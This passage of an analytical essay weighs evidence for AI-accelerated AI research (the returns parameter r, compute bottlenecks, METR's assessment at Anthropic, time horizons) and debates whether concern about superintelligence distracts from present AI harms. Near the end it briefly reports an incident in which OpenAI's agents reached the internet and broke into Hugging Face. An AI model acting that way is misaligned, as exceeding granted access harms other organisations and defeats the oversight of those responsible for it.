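These figures can support claims of very different strength. Progress is faster if AI ability used to double every seven months and now doubles every four. It is accelerating if the doubling time keeps shrinking. It is running away if better AI keeps shrinking the doubling time over many doublings, without needing more people or computers. An intelligence explosion requires runaway progress. A company could get faster progress by giving all its engineers a good coding assistant, and then stay at the new pace for years.

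### Diminishing returns as a number

Software efficiency is the amount of useful AI work people get from a fixed stock of computers. Forecasters write r for the number of times it doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. If AI does the research, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1.

To see why, suppose that AI does all the research on a stock of computers that never grows. Doubling efficiency requires multiplying cumulative effort by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the AI researchers do twice as much research per month as they did one doubling earlier. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the last, so the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(1 − 1/r).

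| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain, if the first doubling takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 27 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3 years and 2 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 1 year and 8 months |

The first doubling can't tell anyone which row they are in, and the second hardly helps. It takes 5.3 months if r is 1.2 and 6 months if r is 1, a difference that would easily disappear in noisy data. (In the growth equation that Ord uses, r is λ divided by β, and the table sets λ to 1.)

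The best-known attempt to estimate r is Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought. They consider AI that can do all of AI R&D, from choosing research questions to testing the finished system. They argue that soon after such AI exists, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. That alone would make progress much faster, but whether progress would then accelerate depends on r.

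To estimate r, they compared how quickly software had improved in several areas of machine learning and computer science with how quickly research effort had grown, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort. For example, if efficiency had doubled three times while cumulative effort doubled twice, r would be 1.5. They found that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown, which puts r above 1. If r is above 1, the first AI systems able to automate the research could produce far better ones within months, on the same computers.

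The headcount is a weak point because researchers also got far more computing power for their experiments during the same years, so some of the progress that this method credits to people may have come from the extra computing power. The r that matters for an explosion on fixed computers would then be lower, and it doesn't have to be much lower to fall below 1. r may also fall as software approaches its limits. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden add to the model the distance to those limits, the initial speed-up, and the waste from having many researchers work in parallel. But they say both papers draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, so the second paper is not independent support for the first.

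The simple model also assumes that AI takes over all the research at once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead models a gradual takeover. When the technology improves by 1 percent, the same computers do somewhat more AI research, and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks somewhat. The model gives each effect its own strength. The tasks left to humans are a bottleneck, so how fast their share shrinks can matter as much as how fast ideas get harder to find.

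### Scarce computing power

AI researchers spend much of their time running experiments, so a company with a million automated researchers might have them all waiting for the same computers. How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is well above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a lack of the other. When σ is 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, just as a haulage firm that already has a driver for every lorry can't deliver more by hiring more drivers.

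Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made what they call the first empirical estimate of σ for leading AI companies, and their two models gave opposite results. In the baseline model, computing power and research labour are strong substitutes, so a shortage of computers need not stop self-improvement from accelerating. The alternative model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, and its estimate of σ is close to 0, meaning that labour can barely substitute for computing power. An idea that works in a small AI system may fail in a large one. If researchers have to test it at nearly full size, a fixed stock of computers can run fewer tests as the largest systems grow.

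Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which model is right. They have little data, especially on wages and on how much computing power goes into research, and they hope to run randomised trials. Eth and Davidson had already identified computing power as a major obstacle, along with the months it takes to train each new system. They thought there were plausible ways round both, because better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs in the past and could continue to do so. This is a good answer if small experiments are informative, which is doubtful under the second model.

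According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), experiments compete for scarce computers with training new systems and running the AI systems that do the research. The paper also lists a shortage of human labour for the parts of the job that AI can't do. Any of these constraints could weaken the link between more capable AI and better algorithms.

### "AI 2027" and its critics

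The most widely read forecast of an intelligence explosion is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, an AI company automates its own research during 2027 and soon has superintelligence. The forecast behind the scenario relied heavily on time horizons, the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the team has called time horizons the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

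In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the timeline model. Part of the model used a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the last, so all the remaining doublings together take ten times as long as the next one. If the next takes four months, the time horizon becomes infinite in 40 months, whether AI can currently do tasks that take a person an hour or a second. The shape of the curve determined most of the forecast, and titotal found little evidence for that shape. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted some of the corrections and revised the model. The team still had a reason to expect the doublings to get faster, since someone who can manage a one-month project needs few new skills to manage a two-month one. By autumn 2026, Lifland's median date for an AI that could take over AI research was around 2030.

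The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against the whole outlook in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world over decades, much as electricity did, because an invention has to become a product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work, which is slow wherever mistakes are dangerous. They also doubt that more research brings proportionately more progress, because AI researchers tend to work on the same popular ideas.

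Their argument about slow adoption is strong for hospitals and courts, but much weaker for the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, up 62 percent in a month. A software explosion inside one company would not depend on anyone else adopting anything. Slow adoption could still limit how that company's AI affected everyone else, at least while people decide where to use it.

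El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argued more directly that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement in the sixty years since Good. He also argued that returns were falling. Annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the annual gain on a popular multiple-choice exam for AI fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores on an exam can't exceed 100 percent, so gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit. El Louadi's charts also showed no sign of acceleration, but that part of his case no longer held the following year.

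### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 studying internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

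The main public evidence is an index that Anthropic computes from many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate. Anthropic's earlier estimate was 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic had not released.

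METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers and that the work it does entirely by itself still accounts for a small part of the speed-up.

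The public can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything confidential, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. Critics quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) question how well METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it depends on.

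The "twice as fast" figure is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. The 1.4 figure may be the better guide to the field as a whole. A company that starts behind can copy what the leaders have already done, and one reason METR gives for why its estimate may be too high is that Anthropic's early progress may have been unusually slow. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which growing spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. That is compatible with METR's finding about training, since companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments.

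METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. If the result is correct, it bears on the dispute over computing power. If labour and computers were useful only in fixed proportions, a surge of AI labour could not have doubled the pace by itself. Either labour and computers can partly replace each other, or Anthropic found ways to learn more from each experiment, or it gave its researchers more computers for experiments. The public version of METR's report leaves all three possibilities open.

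Even taken at face value, the investigation shows little more than that progress became faster. A single jump in pace would produce a chart with one slope before October 2025 and a steeper one afterwards. METR did see signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, which would be acceleration, but the published evidence for this is slight.

### From doubled progress to runaway progress

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks the doubling implies something much larger (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). In Cotra's account, AI improves through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If computing power grows at its usual rate and accounts for half of normal progress, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If it accounts for a third, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.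 Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up is due to AI.

Better algorithms come from labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments has not sped up, labour has to increase by the square of the improvement, which is four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more help from AI. Cotra roughly guesses that AI now speeds up the labour of Anthropic's researchers about tenfold.

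That fits surprisingly well with the staff's reports, which put the figure at about twelve. But the match is weak confirmation, because it depends on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour counted for a third, the same steps would give 8 to 27 times, and if it counted for two-thirds, about 3 to 5 times. The figure of twelve also comes from informal polls on the company's messaging system, which METR considers very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample and its framing, and cited research showing that people judge such things badly. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain earlier in the year, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having everyone work four times faster.

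Cotra next extrapolates to runaway progress. If better AI keeps speeding up the researchers, who then make better AI even sooner, what Cotra calls a "naive" extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. This assumes that the feedback will keep outpacing diminishing returns, so that r stays above 1 even as the easy gains disappear. One doubling of the pace over one year is little evidence of whether this will happen.

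Many forecasters nevertheless changed their minds. Lifland moved his median date for an AI that could take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that the AI Futures Project now gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, and puts the speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo had given only about a 4 percent chance to the acceleration that occurred. Mowshowitz, who is very worried himself, puts the chance of an automated AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent and fears that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the default. The AI Futures Project describes METR's report as the biggest influence on its new dates, so its forecast and METR's findings should not count as separate evidence.

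### What other measurements show

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it doesn't measure how much faster the work is going. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would go only about 1.35 times faster. The real effect could be larger, since AI also helps with the work that people lead, or smaller, if Claude leads the least important projects. Benjamin Todd of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours extrapolates from the company's internal data to nearly full automation by the end of 2027, but the last tasks may well be the hardest to automate.

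Lines of code are an even looser measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

OpenAI has released more detailed figures on how often its AI agents succeed at real research tasks unaided. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. They did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle had more than doubled in seven months. Success rates varied widely by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 35 percent for launching them and 25 percent for writing code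 for the systems that run finished models.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in an October 2026 report that it had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an article in Decrypt, the lab's index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, and a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and investment. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, told an interviewer that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported.

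An interview is weaker evidence than a measurement, and a lab's leaders have reasons to sound impressive. But the two statements may both be true. Ideas get harder to find, so a lab without help from AI would have to keep hiring more people to maintain a steady pace. AI could be supplying much of that extra effort without making the curve steeper. A straight line on DeepMind's chart is therefore evidence against accelerating progress there, but it doesn't show that AI contributes little.

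### Are time horizons the missing measure?

Thorstad invited his critics to name a measure of AI performance that shows consistent exponential growth. METR's time horizons look like the best answer so far. When METR introduced them in March 2025, they had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, and the best models could do tasks that take people about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest time horizon of any public model at up to 27 hours.

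A doubling time of 3.6 months means growth of about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the older rate. *METR time horizons*, a LessWrong analysis from early 2026, had already found growth of about tenfold a year. It predicted that the pace would drop in 2026 or 2027, once the training method behind the recent gains took up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets. By November 2026 the pace had not dropped. Progress on this measure was faster in 2026 than at the older rate, but it did not clearly accelerate during the year.

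The measurements become less reliable as the tasks get longer. METR times skilled people on each task where it can, but timing someone for several days is expensive. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that in the version of the test released in January, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR estimated the times for the rest. The growth rate also depends somewhat on which tasks are in the set.

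A deeper problem is that task length in hours may not measure the size of capability gains. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that benchmarks can rank models without showing how much better one is than another, a problem Bales and colleagues saw in measures of intelligence. A task that takes twice as long is not obviously twice as hard. Moving from one-hour to two-hour tasks might require a new kind of planning, while moving from one-month to two-month tasks might require almost nothing new.

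This affects claims about acceleration too, because Anthropic's index, like the time horizon, is not a natural unit. METR's finding is still informative, because the index rose at one rate on a fixed scale and then at another. That change needs an explanation even if "twice as fast" has no exact meaning.

Time horizons therefore meet Thorstad's challenge as worded, because they measure performance and have grown exponentially for years. They do not show exponential growth in general intelligence, which is the subject of the singularity hypothesis. However, forecasting an intelligence explosion may not require a measure of general intelligence. A measure of how much AI research the systems can do would be enough, provided that the test tasks resemble that research.

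### From checkable problems to research

Naam thinks benchmark tasks don't much resemble AI companies' internal work. He calculates that, at an 80 percent success rate, AI handles tasks of about 16 minutes in OpenAI's internal work and about nine minutes in Google's. Estimates based on benchmark scores are more than thirty times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are generally skilled, while an expert who already knows the particular code can be up to ten times faster. Naam's choice of 80 percent also makes the gap look bigger. In October OpenAI's agents succeeded almost half the time at tasks of two to four hours, very roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. At a 50 percent success rate, then, the difference between experts and other skilled people might explain the whole gap. Naam's stronger point is that the internal results at 80 percent improved far more slowly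 between June and October than the forecasts implied. Those results matter because an agent that succeeds only half the time isn't reliable enough to leave working alone.

Much of the recent improvement in AI comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever succeeded. This works best when a computer can check the answer, which is one reason to expect uneven progress across tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It finds none on a test of unusual machine-learning problems, but it had only about a year of earlier data for that test and could easily have missed a change.

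METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, and the models did much worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he was not surprised and welcomed the move to more open-ended tests. Choosing what to study is a large part of research, and a lab may not learn for months whether it chose well, so this kind of judgement is hard to train.

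Mathematics offers more encouraging evidence about what can be learned from checkable problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 LessWrong post, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade, so AI had not mainly been resolving conjectures that a single counterexample could refute.

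After that, it is hard to argue that AI can only do routine work or never has an original idea. But mathematicians had already chosen these problems and agreed that they mattered, a computer can check a finished proof, and a failed attempt wastes only the time spent on it. An AI company, by contrast, has to decide which of many plausible ideas to test with expensive experiments. The count is good evidence that AI can solve hard problems once somebody has stated them, but much weaker evidence that it can run a research programme.

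AI research can be difficult even when its results can be checked, if people have already found the easy improvements. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a piece of training code run faster. The best result rose from about three times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80% of its merged code*. METR set a similar task, but started with code from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest. Over two years, volunteers had made 82 successive improvements to that code, cutting the time to train a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two.

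The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models could each spend up to $10,000 on reducing that time further. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. METR estimated very roughly that people spend $2,500 for each percent, so the best agents were competitive with humans only on small budgets. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70 percent of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many were not very original.

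Both tests are about making training code faster, and their results differ so widely, 52 times against 1.5 percent, mostly because earlier researchers had left more to find in the first. AI companies' own code presumably lies somewhere in between. The speedrun results date from July, and the models that METR studied at Anthropic in the autumn were newer and had not been released. Repeating the speedrun with each new generation of models would show whether AI's ability to find improvements is growing faster than the improvements are running out, which is what r is meant to measure.

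## How concern about superintelligence could divert attention

Better evidence for an intelligence explosion would justify giving it more attention, but that attention would be taken from other problems. Winfield thought concern about superintelligence was drawing attention away from climate change and bioterrorism, while most later critics think it distracts from the harms AI already causes. Both objections depend on a comparison with how much attention these problems would get if people were less concerned about superintelligence, which nobody can observe.

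### Less than they would have got

Concern about superintelligence crowds out nearer risks if those risks get less attention or money than they would have got without it. Comparing their funding with the previous year's isn't enough to show whether this has happened. Suppose a foundation raises its spending on algorithmic bias from $10 million to $12 million in the year it opens a large programme on superintelligence. If it would otherwise have spent $15 million on bias, the new programme has crowded out $3 million, even though spending on bias rose. If it would otherwise have stayed at $10 million, and its trustees became interested in AI only because they feared superintelligence, bias research has gained $2 million from that concern.

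Shares can mislead too. If newspapers print four times as many articles about AI, and the share about bias falls from a half to a quarter, they are printing twice as many articles about bias as before.

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) describes two ways that interest in AI safety could affect attention to AI ethics. He uses "AI safety" to mean work on AI powerful enough to compete with humanity for control, and "AI ethics" to mean work on problems such as bias, deepfakes, privacy and energy use. If the two fields share a fixed amount of attention, any gain for one is a loss for the other. But interest in AI safety may make people care more about the effects of AI in general, which would increase the total and bring some of the added attention to AI ethics. AI ethics loses attention only if the total grows by less than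 AI safety gains.

Any extra time people spend on AI still has to come from other subjects. People who start reading about AI may read less about the climate, so fear of superintelligence could help AI ethics but reduce attention to climate change. Evidence against the objections of Gebru, Mitchell and other critics who worry about present-day AI may therefore not apply to Winfield's.

### What would have to run short

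Psychologists have suggested that people have a finite pool of worry, so that a new fear makes older ones fade. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten argued about this during the Covid pandemic, after its author, Scott Alexander, criticised the economist Daron Acemoglu for telling people to worry about present-day AI instead of superintelligence. One reader wrote that activists suspect ordinary voters can only worry about so much, unlike philosophy students talking late at night, who can worry about anything. Another thought that dropping a cause frees up worry only if the cause was taking up a lot of it, and that long-term AI risk took up little. People can also pay less attention to a risk without worrying about it less, for example by reading less about surveillance while fearing it as much as ever. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have tested some of this directly in experiments.

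One reader described how concern about superintelligence could reduce attention to nearer risks even if the total amount of attention isn't fixed. If superintelligence sounds silly, everyone who warns about AI may lose credibility and be dismissed, including those who warn about facial recognition.

Nearer risks from AI are most likely to lose coverage if an editor keeps a single slot for AI, because a story about extinction may then displace a report on wrongful arrests involving AI. Space is limited on a front page, as is time in a ten-minute interview. A website can publish any number of articles, but its reporters still have limited time to write them.

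Research budgets are fixed for a year at a time, and a doctoral student can usually write only one thesis, so work on superintelligence can take money and people from other work. It takes them from nearer risks only if they would otherwise have gone there. Häggström came to AI from mathematics, so some of the hours he has given to AI safety presumably came from mathematics rather than from research on bias. The clearest losses may be outside AI. Many AI safety researchers have a background in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the money and time available. A donor who gives a fixed sum every year and switches from malaria nets to AI safety has taken that money from malaria prevention. Thorstad, who told Into AI Safety that he wants people to put more time and money into pressing global problems, therefore has a stronger complaint about this diversion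 than most AI ethicists do.

Legislators' time is probably the tightest limit. The reader who brought up the philosophy students gave this as the opposite extreme, since the Senate can't use the time it spends debating one bill to debate another. But a single bill can cover both deepfakes and dangerous future systems, and the bill it delays may be unrelated to AI, such as one on farm subsidies.

Campaigners, journalists and customers can force a company to respond to only a few demands at a time, and the company has only so many people to test its products. If the public gives a company credit for "safety" in general, its managers can earn that credit by funding research on remote catastrophes and do less about a product that discriminates. Managers can't do this if the public judges the two kinds of work separately.

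### The complaint from 2023 to 2026

The distraction argument became common in the spring of 2023, after two open letters about the dangers of AI. The first, in March, called for a six-month pause in AI development. The heads of the leading AI companies signed the second, a May statement about the risk of extinction. In June, *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) identifies two complaints in the editorial. One is that talk of doom encourages countries to race each other, which brings AI companies investment and weakens calls to regulate them. The other is that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

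The same month, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru described the existential threat as a diversion tactic by people who were investing heavily in AI companies, and questioned the credibility of anyone who switched from praising AI to warning about it. Thorstad's March 2024 blog post, *Harms (Part 1: Distraction)*, argues that companies use such warnings to look safety-minded and so face less pressure over the harm they are doing, while politicians use them to distract from their own failure to deal with present problems. A month later, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell told *El País* that the threat to humanity was very unlikely and speculative, and that putting all the focus on it "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now".

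Others have specified those things. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists harms including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and housing discrimination. Jecker (2024) attributes the diversion of attention to the headline-grabbing nature of existential risk. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) is closer to Winfield, because it compares extinction by AI with the pandemic, the danger of nuclear war over Ukraine, and climate change, and questions whether it is equally pressing. AlgorithmWatch (2025), a campaign group, is milder, accepting that long-term risks are serious but objecting to the outsized attention superintelligence gets while existing systems urgently need governing.

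Critics made this argument again in 2026 after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. An essayist in Prospect was dismayed that journalists asked so little about where such claims came from, and argued that the AI industry had been setting the terms of the debate for years. In the essay, the linguist Emily Bender complains that people in the industry are believed uncritically whether they promise miracles or disaster, while the media ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box". Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, warns that people who base regulations on a fantasy of the future will lose sight of who has power now.

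The essayist accepts that AI might help someone make a biological weapon, and considers this a real risk because it doesn't require a machine that overpowers humanity. So at least one of the two dangers Winfield calls neglected is now partly an AI risk, and people who study dangerous AI may already be working on it.

### Four effects and three questions

Swoboda and colleagues restated the distraction argument as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

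| Supposed effect | Does it exist? | Does the talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes | No evidence that it does | Not necessarily |
| Executives dominate policy debate and argue for self-regulation | Partly | Their existing power is a better explanation | It could |
| Companies frame debate around future risks | Limited evidence | Probably not | Somewhat, if they play down present harm |
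| Politicians write laws for future AI | Recent laws suggest not | Evidence points the other way | In principle |

Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think that ChatGPT explains both the funding and the fear. It probably explains most of the funding, but warnings that AI might overpower humanity could have attracted some by leading investors to think it is powerful. Critics have a better reply on the third question, which is that new investment puts more AI products into use and so gives the same number of regulators more harm to deal with. Nearer risks would then be handled less well, even if no one paid less attention to them.

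The paper points out that many academics, politicians and others signed the extinction statement alongside executives. It adds that tobacco and energy companies also dominated policy debates, usually by minimising the risks, so executives don't need talk of extinction to be heard. A critic can answer that signing a statement doesn't give someone direct access to ministers. Executives may always have had influence, but a minister who believes that only the people building a deadly technology understand it has a new reason to listen to them.

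The evidence about companies' public statements is thin on both sides. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically false pictures in 2024, its chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline. The paper treats this as a sign that companies care about present harm. But customers could see those pictures, and the episode embarrassed Google. People whom the police wrongly arrest because of facial recognition usually aren't customers of the company that made the software. The paper also mentions OpenAI whistleblowers who alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety risks, and infers that OpenAI was trying to limit discussion of all harms. A company could easily limit that discussion while its chief executive gave speeches about the distant future.

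The main example for politicians is California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems in September 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI had also covered bias, fraud and job losses. This is good evidence that politicians still made laws about present harms. It is weaker evidence that legislators' time wasn't diverted, because the California legislature had already debated and passed the bill Newsom vetoed. Superintelligence has also become a much bigger political subject since then.

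Swoboda and colleagues concede that the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023 emphasised existential risk, but they think this is natural at an international meeting, just as climate summits give global warming priority over habitat loss. A critic could reply that heads of government rarely meet about AI, so space on the agenda is scarce and existential risk is likely to crowd out nearer risks.

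The paper concludes that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, although there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about present harm may want companies to remove bias from their training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this does nothing to reduce the danger. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. Readers can check the reasoning themselves, so his job doesn't justify rejecting it, but they have reason to notice how much depends on a few examples that the authors chose.

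I think the bigger weakness is how the paper sets up the argument. Its first premise lists four effects together, so refuting any one of them makes the premise false, but a critic needs only one that diverts attention. Mitchell doesn't need any of them, because her point is that people who are talking about extinction are not talking about something else. That could be true even if no executive or politician had ever exploited it. The paper presents the argument as a reconstruction of a plausible line of thought, not anyone's exact position. That is fair, but it means that the objections to the four effects don't refute Mitchell's claim. She and the other critics still have to supply evidence for it, since they are the ones asserting that nearer risks have lost attention.

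### Regulatory capture

A regulator is captured when it serves the industry it is supposed to oversee. A columnist for ITWeb, a South African technology site, argued in 2026 that AI companies could capture regulators without writing every rule, just by influencing which risks get attention, whose expertise counts and which responses seem feasible. The columnist cited as precedents tobacco companies that worked to weaken public health measures and an oil company whose public statements contradicted its own climate projections. On this view, an agenda built around superintelligence could leave out insecure products, surveillance, and the electricity and water that data centres use.

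These precedents are good evidence that companies try to shape regulation, but both industries did it by playing down danger. AI executives who warn of extinction are doing the opposite, so critics have to explain what the companies gain from these warnings.

One explanation involves licensing. Sam Altman suggested in 2023 that the American government should license companies it trusted to train AI models responsibly. Emad Mostaque, who then ran the smaller company Stability AI, called licences "a kinda moat", and an article in The Conversation argued that licences would help Google, OpenAI and Microsoft keep small competitors out.

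The claim that warnings about existential risk bring in rules only big companies can afford doesn't fit well with the complaint that executives use those warnings to avoid rules by arguing for self-regulation. A company might want both light regulation of its own products and a high barrier for newcomers. But lobbying against bills on privacy or discrimination would support the complaint, while lobbying for licences would support the other claim. Swoboda and colleagues reply that existential risk strengthens the case for regulation, which answers only the complaint about self-regulation.

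Regulatory capture and crowding out are also different harms. A licensing rule that drove out small companies would be bad for competition, but if it required every applicant to test for bias, nearer risks might get more attention than before. Nearer risks would be crowded out if the licensing office assigned all its staff to tests for machine takeover and had nobody left to check for discrimination.

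The columnist's best point is that when people say an AI system has "gone rogue", they may forget to ask who gave it its permissions and who was supposed to be watching. In the break-in at Hugging Face, investigators have to find out both how OpenAI's agents reached the internet and why they then broke into another company. Someone who asks only why the agents broke in could overlook a careless manager, but ignoring that question could mean missing a warning about more capable systems.

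### A one-sided quarrel

In 2022 Aaronson joked that AI ethics and AI safety despised each other like the rival Judean liberation groups in the Monty Python film. Häggström found that almost all the demands for the other side to be quiet came from AI ethics, though he had started his essay expecting to find each side accusing the other of stealing attention. He says the AI safety people he talks to rarely complain about AI ethicists' work, but do complain about being told that their own subject is harmful and that they should stop discussing it. Häggström says his own sympathies are mostly with AI safety.

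The imbalance in complaints isn't evidence against crowding out. If AI safety were taking attention from AI ethics, we would expect AI ethicists to complain and AI safety researchers to be gracious. We would see the same pattern if AI ethicists were wrong about losing attention but resented AI safety's sudden fame. Häggström accepts that only measurement can settle the question. He cites early studies, including a 2023 one by Erich Grunewald, that suggest AI ethics gained attention, but he doesn't treat them as conclusive.

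Häggström thinks the more important question is whether existential risk from AI is real. If it is a "ghost story", as the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker calls it, society should move the resources elsewhere, but if it is real, silencing the people who study it would be a terrible mistake. He is right about what people should do, but whether attention has moved is a separate question.

Häggström also thinks AI ethicists and AI safety researchers should oppose a third camp instead of each other. He calls this camp, which includes the investor Marc Andreessen, accelerationist, and says its main fear is that regulation will slow AI down. He regards ethicists and safety researchers as natural allies because both want companies to be more careful. The philosopher Émile Torres disagrees, because AI safety and accelerationism grew out of the same futurist movements, and expects safety researchers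 to join the race to superintelligence as soon as they think they can control it. Häggström finds some support for this in the conduct of the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who signed the extinction statement and continued the race.

### Motives and effects

Gebru's charge of a diversion tactic is about motives, while Mitchell's claim about lost focus is about effects. An executive could sincerely fear extinction and still draw attention away from bias by discussing that fear in interviews. Another could fake the fear to avoid questions about privacy, but fail because frightened voters demand stricter rules on everything. Swoboda and colleagues think this possibility makes the tactic risky for companies.

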